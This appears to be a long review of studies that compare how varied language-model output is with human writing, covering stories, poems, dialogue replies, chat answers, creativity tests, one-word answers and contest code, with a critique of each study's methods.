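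However, a human story's score depends only on what the models write. If twenty people had independently thought of Kafka's ending, each of their stories would still score highly because GPT-4 never produced it. The result is good evidence that models repeat themselves and that people write things models do not, but it does not show how much people repeat each other.

### Two human stories and a model's story

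Thennal and Hatzel compare human stories with each other and with stories from newer models. They took Reddit stories for 44 prompts, along with stories that ten models wrote for the same prompts, and grouped them into triplets of one reference story and two candidates. The models were four leading ones (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three open models with about 30 billion parameters, and three training stages of a small Olmo 3 model. Each source contributed two stories per prompt, which gave 968 stories and 53,240 triplets. For the full set, GPT-5 reduced each story to its abstract theme, course of action and outcome, and the candidate whose embedding was closer to the reference's counted as more similar.

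When humans wrote both the reference story and one of the candidates, the human candidate won 30.8% of the time. If a story's origin made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. For most leading and mid-sized models, a candidate by the same model as the reference won 80% to 90% of the triplets that included one. The figure for Kimi K2.5 was lower, at 73.9%. When a model wrote the reference, a human candidate won 9.2% to 16.8% of the time.

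The human annotators' judgments agree with the automatic results, though they cover only 100 triplets. When the reference was a model's story, annotators chose another model's story as more similar to it than a human one in 91% of judgments. When the reference was a human story, they chose the model's story over the second human story in 8 of 11 triplets. With so few triplets of this kind, the evidence that people's stories are less like each other than like a model's comes mostly from the automatic method.

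It may seem odd that a human story should resemble a model's more than another person's. Thennal and Hatzel explain this by suggesting that leading models have converged on a generic "mean" narrative, which lies close to many individual human stories but lacks the differences between them. A little geometry makes the idea precise. Treat each story as a point. Let a be the typical distance (strictly, the root mean square) of human stories from their own average position, b the same for a model's stories, and d the distance between the two averages. For stories drawn independently, the mean squared distance is 2a² between two human stories and a² + b² + d² between a human story and a model's. The model's story is therefore closer, on average, whenever

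b² + d² < a²

If a model writes much the same story every time, b is small. If that story lies near the middle of the human range, d is small too. If it lies about as far from the middle as a typical human story does, the two distances are nearly equal and the choice is close to chance.

Thennal and Hatzel found both patterns when they split the models into groups and had GPT-5 judge the triplets directly, keeping only the judgments it gave with full confidence. GPT-5 matched a human reference to the other human story 6.8% of the time for the leading models, 21.6% for the mid-sized models and 50.0% for the small Olmo versions, whose stories were unlike the human ones but still like each other. The researchers interpret this as a trend with increasing scale and further post-training. The groups also differ in many other ways, including developer and training data, so the trend is only suggestive.

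The word "mean" also suggests more than the data support. A story that adds little to its prompt would probably land near the middle of the human range, because all the human stories share that prompt. The models may simply be staying close to their prompts while the Reddit authors depart from them in different ways. Either explanation would produce the same triplet results and a narrower set of model stories. The set also stayed narrow when the researchers briefly tested remedies.

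### Longer stories, coded feature by feature

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied stories of about 5,000 words, which have more room for subplots and flashbacks than stories of 250 words. They took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies and used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each one. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt, giving 61,608 stories in total, including the human ones.

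The researchers derived their list of narrative features from the stories. They used GPT-5.1 to compare structured summaries of 600 stories and propose questions with a fixed set of answers, such as how often the story jumps across time. After removing duplicates, they had 304 features, which Gemini 3 Flash coded for every story. The following table gives some of the larger differences.

| Narrative feature | Human stories | Model stories |
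|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Emotion shown mainly through bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

These percentages show that model stories are formulaic in particular ways. A classifier that used only narrative features, not stylistic ones, separated human from model stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%, where 100% is perfect. Homogeneity is better judged by the spread of the stories, because model stories could be recognisable and still vary widely. Human stories lay on average 33.2 units from their centre, compared with 27.4 for the models, a difference of about a fifth. The centres of the five models were 4.3 units apart on average, while the human centre was 6.6 units from theirs.

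Russell and colleagues conclude that human stories occupy a region of their own, and are not just a wider version of the model cluster. This is compatible with the idea that models write the average human story, although the two seem to conflict. With these distances, the formula above gives typical distances of roughly 47 between two human stories, 44 between a human story and a model's, and 39 between stories by different models. A human story would again tend to be nearer to a model's story than to another human one. The classifier succeeds because it can combine hundreds of small differences, even though the gap between the centres is small compared with the spread of the stories.

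The study also reports that the human story was the rarest of the six for a prompt 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. This figure probably overstates the difference, because a story's rarity depends on its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. Models wrote five-sixths of the pool, so human stories have fewer other human stories nearby even if they are no more varied. The distance from each source's own centre does not have this problem.

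The comparison is also uneven because the models wrote from prompts that briefly summarised the human stories, while the human writers never saw these prompts. The summaries leave out digressions, asides to the reader and other peculiarities, and nothing in them called for the models to add any. The choice of features may also make the sources look more different, because the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for features that would tell them apart. A fairer test would have people and models write long stories from the same independent prompts, which is expensive at this length.

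### A convergence index without human authors

Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reanalysed 51,240 of the StoryScope model stories to ask how much of the similarity between models comes from the prompt. The study used 213 features covering such things as plot, characters, perspective and chronology. For each pair of models, it compared the narrative distance between their stories for one prompt (D_same) with the distance between stories for different but similar prompts (D_matched). The residual convergence index is

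RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The index is 0 if sharing a prompt makes no difference and 1 if different models write stories with identical features. It was 0.409, meaning that stories for the same prompt were about 41% less distant than stories for similar prompts. Every category of feature gave a positive index, from 0.326 for chronology to 0.526 for perspective.

The index of 0.409 cannot separate the models' own convergence from the effect of the prompts, which averaged about 84 words and often fixed the characters or the conflict. Five people writing from the same prompt would also produce stories more alike than those of people writing from different prompts. Showing that the models are homogenised would require the same index for human authors, but the corpus has only one human story per prompt, and each prompt was derived from that story. Sedaghat Payam left out the human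 stories for this reason.

The index also depends heavily on how similar the comparison prompts are. It was 0.397 when only the closest other prompt was used for each story. It fell to 0.352 for the 2,223 prompts whose closest match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, to 0.250 for the 690 with at least 0.75, and to 0.174 for the 383 with at least 0.80. This fall suggests that much of the original 0.409 reflects differences between the prompts, but it does not prove that the index would reach zero with perfect matches, because the sets of prompts differ.

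How the features are coded matters just as much. Sedaghat Payam reviewed AI-assisted labels for 14 features in 400 stories without seeing the original values. The index for this sample was 0.380 with the original coding and 0.187 with the new coding. The two codings agreed exactly on who narrates in 85.5% of the stories checked, but on how far the protagonist takes the initiative in only 28.5%. One person made the final decisions, so the new labels are not necessarily better. Russell and colleagues had reported good agreement between Gemini's labels and human ones on 240 items.

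This disagreement also affects the StoryScope comparison with human authors. Under the new coding, the distance between model stories for the same prompt rose from 0.138 to 0.320, so the automatic labels may miss many of the differences between those stories. The labels may miss just as many differences between human stories, in which case the comparison would still hold, but the recoding did not include any human stories.

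### Sentences, names and stock plots

Models' stories are also narrower in features that need less interpretation. Guo and colleagues had six models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, continue 10,000 Reddit story prompts. The models' stories were less varied than the human ones in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. The researchers then parsed the sentences into trees that show which word depends on which, and measured how far the two sets of trees overlapped. More than 99% of the models' sentence structures fell within the human range. Qwen's and Falcon's ranges each covered about 75% of the human structures and Mistral's covered 66%, but those of Llama, Gemma and OLMo covered only 35% to 39%.

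The models therefore wrote normal sentences but left out many of the kinds that people use. The wide gap between models of similar size suggests that this narrowness is not inherent in the technology. Two features of the design limit the result. The temperature of 0.6 probably accounts for some of the difference in vocabulary, and each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the results do not cover how much each model repeats itself.

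Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that, on average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the models' five most common names in English, Spanish, French and German. In each language except French, the models' top five shared no names with the top five in official registers of given names. Leo led both French lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters and 0.7% of registered births.

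The models clearly do not reproduce the frequencies of names in the population. Novelists do not either, since they choose names for sound, period and genre, and a population register cannot show how concentrated their choices are. Each story also had to include five given pictures or words in a set order, which may have pushed the models towards a certain kind of tale. Names in published short stories would be a better comparison. Hamilton and Mimno made a closer comparison for the repeated settings, checking the stories' lighthouse vocabulary against published literature and finding it uncommon there.

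*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese web fiction, a genre that relies openly on stock situations. The researchers adapted the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who reduced folktales to 31 recurring plot functions, such as a prohibition, a departure or a fight with the villain. Their version has 34 functions, including some typical of web novels, such as the sudden gift of an extraordinary power. Three models each continued the same opening five times, and the researchers recorded each continuation as a sequence of functions.

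Doubao-pro produced only two sequences in its five attempts, and these differed in one step out of seven. All five continuations by DeepSeek-R1 included a victory or defeat, but the events leading to it varied. Qwen3-32b varied the most, with no two sequences alike. Fifteen continuations are too few to rank the models, and the study's test of repetition has no human continuations of the same opening. The genre itself is also repetitive. In the human novels the researchers sampled, at least 60% of the scenes of each common type, such as battles or difficult tasks, followed the same basic pattern.

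Ma and colleagues attribute the repetition to a failure to understand plot functions, because models were poor at labelling the functions in two short passages. However, Doubao-pro and Qwen3-32b tied for the highest accuracy in that test, at 36.4%, even though Doubao-pro's continuations were the least varied of the three and Qwen3-32b's were the most varied. Labelling plot functions and using a variety of them appear to be different abilities.

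### A million poems

The largest comparison, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), covers poetry. It combined 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 subjects. Each of 19 models wrote a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording could determine the results. Sixteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered all the prompts, producing 1.13 million poems.

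Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words and phrases were common in only one family of models. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by the Gemma models and in no more than 2% of those by any other, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Different models also wrote nearly identical lines. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another with "Cold steel walls confine". Models also repeated titles, although the prompts did not ask for any. Eleven models gave the title "The Weight of Light" to a total of 1,219 poems.

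To measure concentration, the researchers counted how many of each model's poems contained each content word (excluding words such as "the" and "of"). The most common 1% of words accounted for 46.3% to 61.5% of these appearances, depending on the model. In a set of 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation, the top 1% accounted for 24.9%. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 30.7% to 49.8% of the models' rhymes and 11.9% of the human ones.

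The human set is small, and Matthews and Hamilton describe it as only an approximate baseline. It consists of published work by many poets, and its forms and subjects are not spread as evenly as the models' were. Size alone can affect the measure. A larger collection contains more rare words, so 1% of its vocabulary is a longer list. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If word frequencies follow this law, the share of the top 1% rises from 53% to 59% as the vocabulary grows from 10,000 words to 40,000. An effect of this size could account for only a small part of the 21-percentage-point gap between the human figure and that of the least concentrated model. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would remove the effect of size.

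The models used many rhymes only rarely. Counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs. Larger models rhymed more words. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they can produce a wide range of words and rhymes but rely on very few. The counts are somewhat inflated because they include French words, formatting errors such as "ech-oes" and accidental coinages such as "unrelentless". Even so, training has probably not erased everything but the stock phrases, since each model still produced thousands of different rhymes. The rare options remain, with low probabilities, as they would if something had sharpened the distribution.

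### Competing explanations for the gap

Ma and colleagues propose that these differences come from a lack of understanding, while Guo and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the pretraining text and the task. More than 80% of OLMo's pretraining data came from web pages and less than 0.3% from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, so the model saw little narrative prose. Guo and colleagues also note that Qwen, whose developers filtered its data only for quality, wrote more varied stories than three models whose developers also filtered heavily for privacy and safety. Thennal and Hatzel point to scale and post-training.

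Comparing a finished assistant with a group of people cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the distance from human writing combines the effects of pretraining, post-training, the chat template and the sampling settings. Qwen and Llama differ in far more than the filtering of their data, and if the cause were a shortage of fiction in pretraining, the base model's writing should already lack variety. Guo and colleagues ran the base versions of their six models on the story task. The base versions had a less varied vocabulary than the finished assistants but more varied sentence structures and meanings, so post-training probably accounts for part of the gap in those two respects. Thennal and Hatzel planned to include the base version of Olmo 3 but dropped it because its stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit.

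## Chat replies and dialogue

### Why early conversation models repeated "I don't know"

Dialogue researchers encountered repetition well before chatbots became popular. In the mid-2010s they trained small neural networks to reply to messages, using millions of exchanges from Twitter or film subtitles. One of these models, trained on 20 million exchanges from subtitles, ranked "I don't know" first in reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". It also generated "My name is John" for the second question, but ranked it lower. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that four stock replies made up 32% of the standard model's output on film dialogue. In the subtitles, only 0.45% of sentences contained the words "I don't know".

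Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that dull replies resemble each other, while interesting ones differ in many ways. Suppose that 10% of film characters answer a question about their name with "I don't know", and the other 90% give one of a hundred equally common names. Each name then has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply even though most characters give a name.

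In this example, the fault lies in how the system picks a reply rather than in the training objective, as the thesis claims. Li and colleagues used beam search to look for the most probable reply. Drawing at random from the same probabilities would produce a name nine times out of ten. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) also suggests that the cause is choosing the most probable reply to a message. A comparison on Twitter data supports this. A cruder search, which takes the most likely word at each step and often misses the most likely reply, raised the distinct score for two-word runs from 0.107 to 0.148. Li and colleagues knew that random sampling would add variety, but they preferred correcting the objective to adding noise to a poor one.

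Their correction scores a reply T to a message S by

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that would fit anywhere. With λ at 1, the score measures how much more likely the reply is after this message than in general. In the example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 2% of all replies to anything, and "My name is John" 0.01%. With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the evasive reply scores −0.35 and the name −0.11, so the name wins.

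The researchers trained their models in the ordinary way and used the new score only when generating replies, which let them change λ without retraining. The penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary fluent sentences, which made some replies ungrammatical, so they applied it only to the first few words. A second version of the method generated a long list of probable replies and reranked them by how well each predicted the message. On film dialogue, the first version raised the distinct two-word score from 0.014 to 0.066. The second reached only 0.030, because most of the replies on its list were already dull.

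On Twitter the second version did better, raising the score from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred its replies to the standard model's by a small margin, but they were told to favour specific replies over generic ones, so their preference is weak evidence that the replies were better. They also preferred it to an older system based on machine translation, whose replies were even more varied, with a score of 0.351.

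This early fault differs from most of the repetition in later studies. The old models gave the same reply to different messages, and the new score counteracts that. A user who sends the same message fifty times still gets the same reply each time, because the score only changes which reply ranks first, and the system always returns that one.

Later models no longer show the old fault in the same way. Guo and colleagues asked their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, to write the missing last line of 10,000 dialogues. The models' lines were more varied than the originals in both vocabulary and meaning, the reverse of the result for stories. This is probably because the dialogues came from DailyDialog, a collection scripted for people learning English, which keeps to everyday topics and a limited vocabulary. The models had no such limits and often steered the conversation towards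 more complex subjects. The result therefore does not imply that they would be more varied than people talking freely. As with the stories, the test did not measure how much each model repeated itself.

Replies can also share a structure while differing in words and subject. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites a finding by Gueorguieva and colleagues that six models share a template for expressing empathy. Two people with different problems would then receive different advice laid out in the same order.

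### Fifty answers to one request

The largest study of repeated answers to the same request uses prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out those with many acceptable answers. This left 26,070 queries, of which 58% asked for creative content and 15.2% for brainstorming (a query could belong to several categories). They then tested more than 70 models on 100 of the prompts and reported detailed results for 25.

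In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although the three models come from different companies. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

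The models sampled at a temperature of 1, so a search for the most probable reply cannot explain these results. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that developers may share data sources, or that one model's training data may include text written by another.

They also tested whether the models' answers could be told apart. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt, selected the 50 most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, one model would account for all 50. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models.

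The study includes human judgments but no answers written by people. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 replies, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. They often disagreed about which of two good replies was better. Scores from reward models, which predict human preferences during reinforcement learning, matched the human ratings less closely on replies that divided people. Training on such scores might discard answers that some people like very much and others do not, but the study did not test this.

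### How similar different ideas are

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same prompt usually are. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers for reference, but the two answers in nearly every pair come from different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and built a stricter baseline from pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

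They identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by embedding and paired answers from different groups. For another 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and assigned every answer to one core idea. The last row of the table gives the corresponding figures from a run in the original study that used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The default settings gave figures at least as high.

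| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a pair shares an idea, because most pairs of different ideas reach it too. The original pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of different ideas do. Even if every pair that shared an idea scored above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of the original pairs would have to share one for 61% of them to score that high.

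This estimate is rough. The percentages in the original study's main results are shares of prompts, grouped by average similarity, rather than shares of individual pairs. If the last row does the same, the comparison mixes two kinds of figure, since an average over 1,225 pairs varies much less than the similarity of a single pair. The stricter baseline may also be too strict, because it consists of models' answers, and a common style could make even their different ideas look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's answers to different prompts were hardly more similar to each other (0.111) than to other models' answers (0.109). Style therefore adds almost nothing when the topics differ, but it could add more when the topic is the same. If people's different ideas are less similar than the models', the excess would be larger.

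The critique is most successful against the original paper's main example. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each of 2,150 original answers compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%. Some of those answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the river accounted for 85.1%, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

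The answers therefore have no sizeable second cluster, but they are at least as concentrated as the original description implied. They also include many rare alternatives to the river, such as a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle. These alternatives matter for possible remedies, because a different prompt can make an alternative more common if the model already produces it occasionally.

Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with eleven others chosen in advance, including love, travel and the internet, and time had the highest within-model similarity of the twelve. The 15 models, from three companies, used two or more ideas for every topic, but across all twelve topics the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, or 39% of all answers.

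The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, a result that is harder to interpret. Drawing 50 answers at random from the pool would include about 22 models, so eight is closer to full separation between models than to full mixing. Nobody has measured the same count for 25 varied writers answering the same prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the main measurement with newer models and different prompts, and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original study. The labels also show that much of this similarity comes from repeated ideas and not only a shared topic. The chat studies show that models concentrate on a few ideas, but not that they do so more than people would, because neither research team has usable human answers to these prompts.

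### Creativity tests taken by people and models

In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), published in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), Wenger and Kenett gave three standard psychological tests of creativity to people and to 22 language models. They recruited 114 participants online and removed 12 who seemed to be bots. The main comparison uses seven models, one from each developer, so that closely related models could not inflate the similarity.

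In the Alternative Uses Test, a participant lists creative uses for an ordinary object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, the participant starts from a given word and repeatedly writes the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant lists ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The researchers turned each participant's whole response into one embedding and measured the cosine distance between responses from different participants. They also scored the originality of each response automatically.

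| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models and people scored about the same for originality, with models slightly ahead on two tests and people on the third. On all three tests, however, the models' responses were much more similar to each other than the people's were. The average distance between responses was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations smaller for models than for people.

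Length and format could produce part of this gap. In the first version of the Alternative Uses prompt, the models described each use in more words than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, which raised the models' distance only from 0.427 to 0.459. When they kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a smaller but still large gap. The number of uses on each list may also matter, since two long lists about forks will tend to overlap. The Divergent Association Task avoids this problem because everyone gives ten words, so its gap, the smallest of the three, may be the most reliable estimate.

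The human answers could also have been contaminated, because online participants sometimes use chatbots. Wenger and Kenett checked their data against answers that other researchers had collected in person before language models became popular. The variety was broadly similar, a little higher on some tests and lower on others. The statistical evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest, because the tests treat all pairs of models as independent, although each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs for a prompt. Even so, the gaps are so large that the direction of the result is not in much doubt.

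Switching developers did not help much either. On the same enlarged set of objects, five Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, and models from different companies had 0.445. The researchers did detect a slight family resemblance in the shape of the distributions.

Demanding bold, original answers and promising a $200 reward in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Demanding bland, unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the usual instructions at all rather than from the request for creativity.

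### One word from each of 105 models

Parikh avoids embeddings by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. The census gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When models were asked only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Answers varied more in other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%.

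The effect persisted without the one-word limit, and oak still led 95% of the replies about trees. The limit did change some answers. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, while Vincent van Gogh was the most common in free replies. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to choose the same alternative. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

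Parikh compared the models with people using published norms in which American students had listed examples of a category, counting only each student's first example. Twenty categories appeared in both sets. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of students. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students, but it made up only three of 828 model answers.

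Comparing eight answers per model with one per person is not quite fair, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The leading answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's votes. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The two groups performed different tasks, since the students were beginning a list and the models were giving their only answer. The students, tested around 2004, were also a narrow group, but a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap. The main exception to the pattern came when they were asked for a country. The United States was named by 66% of the students, which reflects who they were, and only twice in the models' 820 answers.

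Wording matters more than these averages show. When asked for "a gemstone", the models answered mainly diamond, sapphire, ruby or emerald, and diamond's share rose from 30% to 88% when the prompt used "a precious stone", the wording in the human norms. Parikh tested the norms' wording on a smaller panel of 44 models, for this category and five others where the two wordings differed.

The census also shows that models do not simply reproduce the word frequencies of general text. The leading answer was the most common word in such text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Potato is more common than carrot, for example, but appeared in just four of 828 answers about vegetables. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer's share would have averaged 12%, not 63%. The training text could still be the source, because people may write "carrot" more often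 than "potato" when they need an example of a vegetable, and general word counts do not capture that.

Models still differ considerably in how conventional they are. Parikh scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers, where surprisal is −log₂ of an answer's probability among the other models' answers. Each extra bit means that an answer is half as common among them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00 bits, and Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Major companies' assistants tended to score low, while lightly trained models and those tuned to adopt a persona were more unusual. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, doing so raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

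The census compares exact words and uses old human data, while the creativity tests rely on embeddings and cover only seven models. Despite these different weaknesses, both find that models are much more alike than people are, so chat replies are probably also more concentrated than human ones. However, the human evidence covers only single words and short lists, not the mottos, advice and metaphors that people request from chatbots.

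### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend over time in the similarity of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 chat prompts from Jiang and colleagues' study once and listed uses for ten objects. They divided the 27 months that had releases into nine consecutive groups and measured the distance between models from different companies within each group. To stop companies with many models from dominating the results, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group.

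The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions. For the Alternative Uses Test, it fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest, but for the chat prompts it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The fall on chat prompts is small enough that a change in the length or layout of answers might explain it, and the study did not control for either. Length might also affect the larger fall, because the study embedded each list of uses as a whole and newer models may write longer lists. The earliest groups also contain few models, so each of those models strongly influences the slope.

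The repetitions show that the trend does not depend on which model represents a company, but not that it would hold for other prompts.

Parikh found a less uniform pattern in one-word answers. Across 58 models in six major families, later releases were on average slightly more conventional. The trend weakened to a correlation of −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, when small, fast models and large models were each compared only with their own kind. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5 and its immediate successors, but several later ones, including Fable 5 (1.76 bits) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), moved away from the common answers. Others of the same generation, such as Sonnet 5 (1.19), stayed close to the common answers.

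Patel and colleagues compare models with others released at about the same time, while Parikh compares each model with the whole panel, most of it recent. An old model could therefore look unusual in the census only because common answers had changed, although the ranking stayed almost the same when Parikh gave three release periods equal weight. Convergence seems real for lists of uses and for several companies' one-word answers. The measured change is slight for ordinary chat requests, and the reversal among Claude models suggests that developers' choices can undo it.

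## Computer code compared with human solutions

The chat studies lacked human answers to the same prompts, but programming contest websites keep large numbers of the programs people submit. Researchers can therefore compare a model with many people who worked from identical instructions. A computer can also check every program by running it on test inputs. This avoids a problem with stories, where an ending that makes no sense still counts as a different ending.

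In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 programs per problem from several small models and sorted them into groups of near-duplicates. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the effective number of groups on a set of contest problems was 47.6 across all programs, but only 3.3 among those that worked. Most of the apparent variety came from incorrect programs.

### Wording, structure and algorithm

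*How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) discusses two algorithms for counting the possible three-digit passwords when each digit is from 1 to N. One calculates N³, and the other lists every combination and counts them. If N is 9, both give 729, the first after two multiplications and the second after going through all 729 passwords.

Programs can also differ in less important ways. Renaming a variable changes only the wording. Three nested loops have a different structure from a single call to a library function that lists combinations, but both programs use the counting algorithm.

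Le Bronnec and colleagues measure structural similarity with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores edits such as renamed variables. In one of their examples, two programs that find the largest number in a mixed list have a JPlag similarity of 1.00 but a word overlap of only 0.45. Another pair for the same task has a lower JPlag similarity (0.68) but a higher word overlap (0.56). Neither measure directly identifies which algorithm a program uses.

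### Counting algorithms

Lee and colleagues tried to count the algorithms directly. They took problems from two contest sites, AtCoder and CodeForces, collected up to 100 solutions per problem from open models and 20 from OpenAI's, and kept only the correct ones. They used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to explain how pairs of programs worked and judge whether they used the same algorithm. They then computed an effective number of algorithms from the resulting groups.

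Across both sites and three levels of difficulty, the human solutions scored between 2.1 and 2.8 and the models' solutions between 1.0 and 1.7. The lowest model scores mean little because they come from AtCoder problems that the models almost never solved. GPT-4o solved far more problems than the open models but scored only 1.1 to 1.4, which its smaller samples may partly explain. Sample size is unlikely to explain the higher human scores, since the CodeForces problems averaged only 14 to 18 human solutions each.

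Instruction tuning lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the easiest AtCoder problems from 1.65 to 1.54 and raised it everywhere else. The tuned model also solved more of those other problems, so it had more correct programs that could differ from one another.

The weak point of the method is the judge. In one case, Llama classed listing all the passwords as similar to using the formula because both programs count the same thing. Human annotators also find the decision hard. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.58 for programs with moderately different text and 0.25 for programs with very different text.

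### DivAlgo

In *DivAlgo* (October 2026), Jangra and Muresan made a much larger comparison. They gave 24 models 1,000 contest problems and asked for 50 C++ programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8. They kept the programs that passed every test and compared them with an average of 26.6 correct human programs per problem.

To compare so many programs, the researchers trained a similarity measure. They had three commercial language models rate 14,195 pairs of human programs on a four-step scale from identical to very distinct, then adjusted an existing embedding model for code to match these ratings. They computed Vendi scores from the adjusted model's similarities. They also checked the measure against the majority rating of six models on 700 other pairs. Given one pair that the majority rated as different and one that it rated as alike, the measure ranked the two correctly 73% of the time,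 compared with 69% before the extra training and 50% for guessing.

The human programs had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The best model, Gemini-3.8-flash, scored 4.84, or 34% of the human score. This is higher than Jangra and Muresan's summary figure of about 31% because Gemini produced 42.8 correct programs per problem, which raised its score. The percentage fell to 31% in a fairer comparison, where the researchers drew equal numbers of human and model programs, about 25 each.

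| Measure | Gemini-3.8-flash | People | Model as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, all correct programs | 4.84 | 14.27 | 34% |
| Vendi score, equal numbers of programs | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Mean distance, trained embeddings | 0.175 | 0.374 | 47% |
| Mean distance, dependence graphs | 0.046 | 0.215 | 21% |

The dependence graphs in the last row show which steps of a program rely on which others. Human solutions are much more diverse than the models' on all four measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, so the figure of "31% of human diversity" applies only to the Vendi scale.

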